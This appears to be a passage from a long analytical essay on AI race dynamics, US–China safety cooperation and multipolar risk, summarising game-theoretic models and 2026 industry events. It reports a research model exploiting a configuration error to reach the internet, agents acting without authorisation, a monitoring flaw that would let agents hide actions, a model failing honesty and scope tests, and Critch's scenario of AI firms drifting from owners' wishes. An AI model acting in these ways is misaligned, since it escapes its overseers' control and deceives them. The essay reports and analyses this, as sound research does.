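*Protocols*, meaning written procedures and standards, get the best ratings because they mostly record what everybody already knows. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, when a model is too dangerous to release, or how to protect a model from theft without revealing their own defences. The main danger is that states and companies will use standards bodies to push rules that favour themselves. This has happened before, though Bucknall and colleagues consider it the exception in China's case.

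*Infrastructure* includes shared software and computing clusters. A cluster is useful for safety experiments but just as useful for building something dangerous, and one partner could tamper with it. *Evaluations* test what a model can do. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can improve the model. For example, telling a model to think step by step made it much better at many tasks, and developers now build this instruction into some of their products. Anyone trying to build a model that can help make a weapon can also use a good test of that ability to measure their progress. Writing such a test requires a good deal of knowledge about weapons.

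The differences between the four areas are smaller than they may sound, since nothing is rated worse than "moderate" and each area contains exceptions. Rivals could, for example, jointly test the software that monitors AI systems, or study which kinds of evaluation are reliable, without much risk. The ratings are also based on the authors' judgment rather than measurements, and they cover risks but not benefits. Leaving out benefits matters most for protocols, because rivals who write down only what they both know give little away but also learn little.

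The four areas don't include training methods that make a model do what people want, although these are what most people would first think of as alignment research. Bucknall and colleagues mention training from human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance, so it would presumably do badly on the first two risks they consider. Someone could accept these findings, cooperate with China on verification, and still keep their best alignment method secret.

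Scientists already cooperate more than governments do. Since 2017, American AI researchers have collaborated with researchers in China more than with those in any other foreign country, although Americans do most of their safety research without foreign co-authors. In April 2025, researchers from both countries and several others met in Singapore to agree on priorities. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. One of its aims is to find work in which competitors share an interest. It is not binding, but it suggests that American and Chinese researchers can describe the technical problems in the same terms.

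### Trading technology for restraint

Even if rivals can share research safely, the leader needs a reason to do so. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model of a race between a leader and a laggard to look for such a reason.

Each side's research produces discoveries at unpredictable times, and these accumulate. A discovery benefits the side that makes it, but some turn out to harm both sides when first used. The first side to reach "transformative" AI gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous kind of technology. If the laggard accepts, both make progress without duplicating work, and the leader has less reason to rush.

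In the model, paying the laggard to stay out of the race doesn't work. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays every year, it will stop once the laggard has fallen too far behind to be a threat. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

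Whether the leader and the laggard can reach a deal therefore depends partly on the size of the gap between them. If small advances in AI aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete. If small advances and the final prize are both valuable, a distant laggard still competes but can't put enough pressure on the leader to get a deal. A deal can also fail when the gap is very small, presumably because the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up.

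Small advances in AI are clearly valuable today, so the model weakens the case for seeking the widest possible lead. Chip controls that push China further behind might remove America's reason to keep an agreement, and China's reason to believe that it would. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so we can't use it to judge whether seven months is too much or too little.

China also gets some American technology through distillation, without promising anything in return. If distillation really recovers about half of the natural lead, the United States would be offering to trade something that China already takes. Better defences against distillation would improve America's bargaining position, so people who favour cooperation have a reason to support them too.

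Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could have built the weapons, but only nine did. Other things contributed to this restraint, such as American promises to defend allies, and some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the bargain requires the two sides to separate what they will share from what the laggard must give up, which is harder with AI. Inspectors can usually tell a power station from a bomb, but the same AI model may both write business software and attack a hospital's computers.

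Stafford and Trager show that a bargain between rival states can survive even when neither can fully observe the other. They add that a leader who hides a discovery usually can't make money from it. The second point has become less reassuring as companies have learned to profit from unreleased models by using them to do research.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less than this. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They don't even use the same name for the subject. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side refers to "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, and the Chinese side refers to AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording,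 according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said work on the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, an incident channel and a list of best practices are both protocols, the area with the lowest risk. Discussing how to test models is also much safer than testing them together, as long as neither side explains its techniques for getting a model to perform at its best.

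Neither side has promised to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. His reason, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, was that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a small gap can make a bargain possible or prevent one, and McGuire evidently thinks this gap makes agreement harder.

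The incident channel could still be useful, but it needs several things the announcement didn't provide. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to judge how serious each incident is.

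Experts already differ over where to set that threshold. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Even so, it helped convince Amodei that the whole industry had to slow down.

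## How competition between developers affects the use of safety methods

Companies face a version of the problem that rival states face. A developer that spends six more months making a model safe may lose its customers to a competitor. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out when developers will leave safety methods unused. The best-known model is old and very simple, but this section describes it in detail because many later models correct it in some way.

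### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works properly, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At zero enmity a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

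Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the laggard can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That would give it a payoff of about *s* − *d*, since its AI would work that often. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). So it stays behind as long as:

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d

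which simplifies to:

s ≤ d/e

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake. That level is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

It describes the best case. The race also has other equilibria, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The leader's safety in these can be anywhere between *d* and *d*/*e* (if ties go to the leader). In the worse ones, the leader keeps its safety low because the laggard has set its own even lower. But the laggard would regret winning narrowly with so little safety, so these equilibria depend on a rather implausible threat.

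### Adding an alignment tax

In the original model, every team gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety. Real methods vary in cost, so it is useful to add an alignment tax *k*, which isn't in the paper:

score = c − k × s

To overtake, the laggard now has to set its safety *d*/*k* below the leader's. The same reasoning as before gives a best-case safety of *d*/(*k* × *e*), again capped at 1. Some invented numbers show what this means:

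| | Lead (d) | Tax (k) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Half the tax | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Half the enmity | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Half the tax and half the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Lowering the tax is mostly engineering work, while lowering enmity is mostly political. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects. In this model, the same percentage cut in either the tax or enmity has the same effect on risk. The risk disappears once *k* × *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which takes a 60% cut in either one alone or a cut of about 37% in both. An engineer who thinks politics is a distraction could therefore be right that lowering the tax is enough, but only if engineering alone can cut it by 60%.

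The last row of the table shows how publishing a safety method can fail to reduce risk. Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method that halves what developers must sacrifice for safety. If the method also makes models more useful, and a competitor benefits so much that the laboratory's lead halves, the risk is the same as before the method existed. Critch's advice to think about who will receive a technical idea therefore applies even if everyone who receives it uses it for safety.

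Cutting the tax does have one advantage over cutting enmity, because it raises the leader's safety in the worst equilibrium. That safety is *d*/*k*, which doesn't depend on enmity, and halving the tax raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. Companies that distrust each other enough to end up in a bad equilibrium might gain more from a method with a lower tax than from less enmity.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five, assuming that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and enmity between teams is at its maximum.

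These percentages come from a simplified model and aren't estimates of any real danger. In the model, the race has a single finish line, and the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Nobody can sign a contract, pass a law or learn anything during the race. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out harm from interactions between several systems. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but in reality customers will sometimes pay for it.

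### Competitiveness as a requirement

If developers in a race won't accept a high alignment tax, a researcher who wants them to use her method has to keep that tax low. Christiano used the term in 2019 for what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, compared proposals for building safe advanced AI. Competitiveness was one of his criteria, so a proposal had to do more than be safe on paper.

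A method can be uncompetitive because it makes a model expensive to build or because it makes the finished model worse to use. For example, if a method requires people to check a million answers during training, at five minutes each, the work would take about 83,000 hours. Roughly 40 people could do that in a year, and a large AI company could easily afford it. But if people had to check every answer the finished product gave, and it gave 100 million a day, the company would need about a million checkers working eight-hour days. No company would do this voluntarily while a competitor sold unchecked answers.

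Because competition may discourage developers from using expensive safety methods, much alignment research tries to replace human checking with something cheaper, such as a second model that does most of the checking. Researchers can thus take competition into account without engaging in politics. They treat it as a given and design methods that developers could still use under competitive pressure.

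Researchers who treat competition between developers as fixed may abandon expensive methods that a regulated industry could use. If a law required every company to check some of its models' answers by hand, none would lose customers to a competitor that skipped the checks. Governments regularly impose costs like this on airlines and drug companies. A researcher who expects such a law should be willing to work on slower methods, so the technical decision about which methods to study depends partly on a political forecast.

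Factors other than lost usefulness also affect whether a developer adopts a safety method. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a "rushed reasonable" developer, who cares about safety but has limited time and weighs it against usefulness. This describes some decisions well. For others, the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of what is politically feasible, but may not be most of the explanation. A precaution that barely reduces usefulness can go unadopted because it annoys an influential executive, or because nobody in the company is responsible for it.

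Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organization, adds that capability research increases a developer's safety budget, because a company with a better model can give up some performance and still have a product that people want. In the two-team race, though, better capability increases the winner's safety only if it increases the lead, *d*, which stays the same if both teams improve at the same rate.

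### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In the table above, a method with a lower tax makes the leader safer. The leader gives up the same amount of score for safety, *d*/*e*, whatever the tax, so it gets more safety when the tax is lower. Real developers might instead use a lower tax to build something more powerful.

Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model in which better safety methods don't always reduce the risk from AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

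The explanation is *risk compensation*, in which people respond to a safer activity by taking more risks. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride a little faster, but the helmets still make them somewhat safer. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition makes the effect stronger among AI companies, because each can use the extra safety to outcompete the others, and that this can eliminate the safety benefit completely.

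A safety method could raise the chance of an accident by leading a company to release a riskier model. Suppose a company can release either a cautious model that would earn $10 billion or a more powerful one that would earn $15 billion. The cautious model has a 1% chance of an accident that destroys all the earnings, and the powerful one has a 40% chance. The cautious model is worth $9.9 billion on average and the powerful one $9 billion, so the company releases the cautious one. Then researchers halve the powerful model's risk to 20%. It is now worth $12 billion on average, so the company switches to it, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 20%.

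The result would be different if competition had already pushed the company into taking the bigger risk. If the powerful model could earn $20 billion, it would have been worth $12 billion even at the original risk. The company would have released it anyway, so halving the risk would have made everyone safer. A large enough advance would help in both cases. If researchers cut the risk of the powerful model to 0.5%, that model would be safer than the cautious one.

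Modeling Cooperation reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. Small improvements in safety help most when companies are already operating near the limit of performance and have little room to take more risk. If companies are fairly cautious, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. This implies that alignment researchers' modest discoveries do the most reliable good at the least responsible companies.

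Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice, because that would require two restrictive assumptions. More plausibly, companies will use up part or all of the benefit. Risk compensation also depends on companies gaining from extra performance. In the two-team race, a team gains nothing from winning by a larger margin, so it has no reason to trade spare safety for performance. Companies that sell AI usually do gain from a better product, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

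None of this is a good reason to stop working on safety. But a researcher with a partial solution might ask whether it will make companies comfortable releasing a system they now hold back, which would put those companies in Krueger's "ditch of danger".

### Developers who fall behind

The two-team race also suggests that a bigger lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines a race in which competitors can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. The paper is about states, but it also applies to companies if one company's accident would hurt the others.

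In this model, a lagging developer waits unless it is close to the leader and hates losing, in which case it is willing to cut corners on safety and gamble. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Let a disaster cost the laggard 1 and a loss cost it *e*, and suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance *p* of winning and a chance *r* of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Deploying early is worthwhile when:

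e > r / (p + r)

If gambling gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, it gambles when *e* is more than 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5% and the risk of disaster is the same, it gambles only when *e* is more than about 0.67. So improving a distant laggard's chances can make it more dangerous at first, even if catching up completely would make it safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. The 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The more often a player chose the unsafe option, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied.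 The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it didn't.

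The clearest other pattern was that people tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest analyses, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly double if their opponent had made one in the previous round. People who were behind also tended to play less safely, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position was only just statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

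The experiment also differs from an AI race because a reckless player could hurt only themselves, and members of the public playing for small sums may not behave like the board of an AI company. But if developers copy their rivals as the players did, a visible decision to skip or run a safety test could spread quickly.

### What rivals know about each other

It seems natural to want AI companies to be open about how capable their models are. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can increase the danger. Take two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their formulas give these average risks:

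| | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Each team knows only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities can't respond to being weak or to having a rival close behind. But ignorance is unrealistic for today's companies, which constantly test their own AI models. Comparing the bottom two rows is more useful, though neither is consistently safer in the model.

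Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain that competitors who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race is as decisive as possible, since the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high.

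Competition between AI companies favours openness for now, because a small lead doesn't win the whole market. Customers often stay with a slightly worse model because they already use it or because it is cheaper. That could change if the first company to automate AI research pulled far ahead of the rest. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about research on such races, says that public knowledge seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one theoretical model, including its own.

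### Could developers slow down together?

All of these models assume that competitors can't agree to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so", he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two companies that each become willing to stop once the danger is high enough, as long as the other stops too.

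If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because the first company to stop knows that its rival will see this and follow. If each would find out only after a long delay, stopping alone is pointless, and both companies may race until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other is reckless and will never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

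Faster detection doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can tempt a company to wait until it sees its rival stop, and if both wait, neither stops. A modest amount of monitoring could therefore be worse than less, though much faster detection would solve the problem.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, gives alignment research a direct role. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed and that danger arises only when the most capable AI model gets ahead of it. Each of two companies can race, slow down or pause. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing does not last but *pacing* does, in which companies that are level wait for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, either pattern can last.

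Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, which is a separate reason for technical alignment work from making a safety method less burdensome to use. But even if safety progresses almost as fast as companies can develop AI, racing can remain an equilibrium, so companies that start out racing may continue. Work that makes AI less dangerous without speeding up later safety research could also encourage racing, another form of risk compensation, because companies race when they think the danger is low.

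Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when companies can hide their most capable models for a while. A company that secretly breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This supports Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the benefits of slowing down. In its scenario, three companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each uses for capability research, they take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance.

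In Gan's model, more safety research reduces the risk much less. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% and went on racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. How strongly this supports politics over engineering depends on the model's assumption that five times as much computing power makes safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up alignment research enormously will reject that figure, and therefore the comparison based on it.

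The other inputs are uncertain too. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore estimate how much of the danger would be due to competition if companies raced that fast, but not whether they will. Removing the contest for the commercial prize, before changing anything else, eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest eliminates 69% of the difference.

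A company that follows the rule alone achieves much less, since its rivals slow down only partly. Gan draws the same lesson from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce the danger at a given speed, but each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

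Gan's race would also end if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and publishing would also help foreign rivals. So the proposal mainly shows how much of the problem comes from the hope of getting ahead.

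Other economists reach different conclusions about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. This seems to favor mergers, although Ball and Hackemann value competition because it protects users from censorship.

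Competition can even make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company may hold back in order to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. If both companies do this, neither releases anything, which is safe but wasteful. They expect companies to deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and this becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike.

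### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy both allow the company to take account of its competitors when deciding how cautious to be.

There is a sensible case for competitor clauses. If a reckless rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back an equally dangerous one may lose its business without making anybody much safer. But in the two-team race, the leader is kept from being safer by a laggard that might cut corners, and a competitor clause makes that pressure part of company policy. Two companies with such clauses could also each cite the other as a reason to be less careful, whereas a company that promised to be careful no matter what would give its rivals no such excuse.

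Developers have been more cautious than the simplest models of competition would suggest. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model, as Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), during the second pause the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic also paused some of its work in 2026.

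OpenAI called off the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

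OpenAI twice stopped training and held back a product despite fierce commercial competition, without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. This is evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint. However, the pauses and the wait for a new Astra took only weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months.

They also don't show how OpenAI would have behaved without competitors. The company had just gone through the attack on Hugging Face, was looking for new investors, and has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has reasons to be careful that have little to do with concern for humanity.

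The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good for business. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts wants the agent to stay within its permissions and report honestly on what it did. The alignment tax for such behavior could be close to zero or even negative, since a more obedient agent sells better. In that case, competition encourages developers to use the safety methods that produce this behavior, as it did with the training that made InstructGPT more helpful.

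Customers can't reward safety measures they can't see, though. In October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during their pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. No buyer of Astra would have noticed this, and a competitor that left a similar weakness unfixed would have lost no sales. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

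## Whether aligned systems can still cause harm together

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the systems might cause harm together. Suppose a charity awards one grant by lottery among 100 applicants, who each submit one eligible application and so have a 1% chance. One applicant asks her AI assistant to improve her odds. It writes 20 eligible applications, which raises her chance to about 17%. The other 99 applicants then do the same. Everybody's chance returns to 1%, and the charity has 2,000 applications to read instead of 100.

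AI assistants can cause harm together even when each one obeys its owner. Großmann describes a real case in which anyone could always flood a public agency with comments or filings, but the work put most people off until AI removed most of it. He argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. Most people could tolerate delays at an agency such as a grant office, but alignment researchers disagree about whether the same kind of problem could destroy humanity, or whether assistants that serve their owners so well would help them avoid it.

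### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being the cause. The stories are set in a *multipolar* future, where many AI systems with different owners compete and none dominates.

In the first story, researchers publish a method that lets AI plan as well as use language. Technology companies use it to build assistants that study a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the assistants run their staff directly. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

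The most automated firms start trading mainly with one another because they close deals faster than people can. Between them, they supply materials and power, construct buildings and use robots to make almost anything. Eventually they need nothing from outside their network, which Critch calls the *production web*. One firm develops an assistant that can write software, including better versions of the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the web's workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

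Goods become very cheap. Each firm is roughly maximising production in its industry, but its real objectives lie in opaque software that its makers tuned during the early boom. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Nobody can make a good legal case against them, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting very low prices. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms and can't stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

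Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being left behind, but it ends the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. He calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, so shutting down or fixing one company leaves room for another. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against human extinction, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

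One reader, who has every researcher he mentors study the post, doubted its economics because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes rebel. Those factors would slow the scenario the post describes, but wouldn't necessarily change its outcome.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano replied that the firms in the story don't sound aligned. An aligned firm would also automate, trade and produce as fast as its rivals, but its shareholders would own the proceeds and could spend them on staying alive. He argued that competition explains why the firms produce so much, but not what society does with the results. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. If oxygen were running out, aligned systems capable of building factories could put the same effort into securing it.

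Christiano also doubted that owners who spend money on human needs would lose much influence to owners who reinvest nearly everything. He estimated that if one family reinvested 95% of its income and lived on the rest, while everyone else reinvested 99%, the family's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third. Either way, the family would be thousands of times richer than at the start.

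Critch answered that the automated chief executive is doing what its board told it to do. At first it checks in with the directors regularly, but they find that this slows the firm down, so they tell it to check in less. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to carry on anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop reducing oversight in this way, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder one.

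Christiano wouldn't call that chief executive aligned. He considers it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision but drifts away from what the owner really wants.

Some of this is a disagreement about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he worries that small shortfalls compound. If each decision preserved 99.99% of the match between a firm's conduct and its owners' wishes, and nobody corrected the drift, only 37% of the match would remain after 10,000 decisions. Regular check-ins would correct it, but competition gives the firm's directors a reason to skip them.

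Rohin Shah thought the production web story needed two failures, one of alignment and one of coordination, and would stop being plausible if people fixed either. Critch agreed. The machines in the story are therefore not perfectly aligned, and competition keeps people from correcting their modest faults. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, though he thought their interest in a problem mattered more.

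### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, thought a few governments could stop the production web. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China had over 40% of the world economy, and governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Leaders with honest and capable AI advisers would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, which would give them a strong incentive to make a deal. He thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its owner would remove the great majority of the risk.

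Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most.

Shulman's argument requires advisers that are both loyal and good at forecasting. Another commenter imagined two governments whose AI systems honestly believe that automatic threats of retaliation will keep the peace. The systems explain the threats to their leaders and persuade them, but the systems are wrong. Something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to run such a war ought to be able to forecast the risk, and he doubted that leaders would hand over control so completely to systems that couldn't. He may be right about very capable AI, but governments could delegate decisions before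 AI gets that good.

### The systems people deploy first

Developers may delegate to AI early because, in what Krueger calls the "ditch of danger", they are tempted to deploy it as soon as it is useful, even if it isn't yet trustworthy. Christiano's honest chief executive might therefore arrive after less honest ones have taken over most companies.

Krueger also expects people to connect these systems in ways that nobody planned. He imagines a "primordial soup" of language models, physical machines and networks, in which everyone relies on components that they can't fully inspect and that other people control. Keeping people in charge of it would be very slow, since an organisation may take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do, while machines can respond in milliseconds.

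Risks that look negligible for each system could also add up. If companies deployed 100,000 systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%.

Krueger would also worry about AI systems that were perfectly aligned with their users. He asks what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws in our rules that they aren't clever enough to exploit now, much as the grant applicants did. His case for expecting early deployment rests on incentives, not on what companies have done, and it applies less to a company that has to pay for most of the damage its systems cause.

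### When nobody needs people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, people may gradually lose influence without any system seizing power. A loss in one area can cause losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to lobby against taxes that would support displaced workers.

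This is harder for Christiano to answer, because an aligned firm protects its shareholders. Someone who owns no shares, and whose work nobody needs, gets nothing from the firm and has to rely on the state. Even shareholders can be harmed, because, as a commenter pointed out, a company can raise the value of its shares by doing something that poisons its shareholders.

Critics of the disempowerment argument have given an answer like Christiano's, that we could ask a wise and aligned AI how to avoid the danger. One sceptic of this plan asked who "we" were, and imagined an AI that politely confirms the problem and says the government needs massive reform. The AI then explains that it can't give advice on destabilising a government, because that would be illegal and the government's monitors are watching, and offers some mental health advice instead.

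The joke is fair, because advice helps only people who still have the power to act on it. But people lose that power gradually, and while they can still vote, they could tax AI companies or demand shares in them. The criticism is therefore a good one if the advice comes early and developers build assistants that are willing to give politically unwelcome advice. Some governments would see that willingness as a fault.

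### Training models to win an audience

Nobody can run an experiment on the world economy, but researchers have tested smaller versions of these problems. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. (Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates.)

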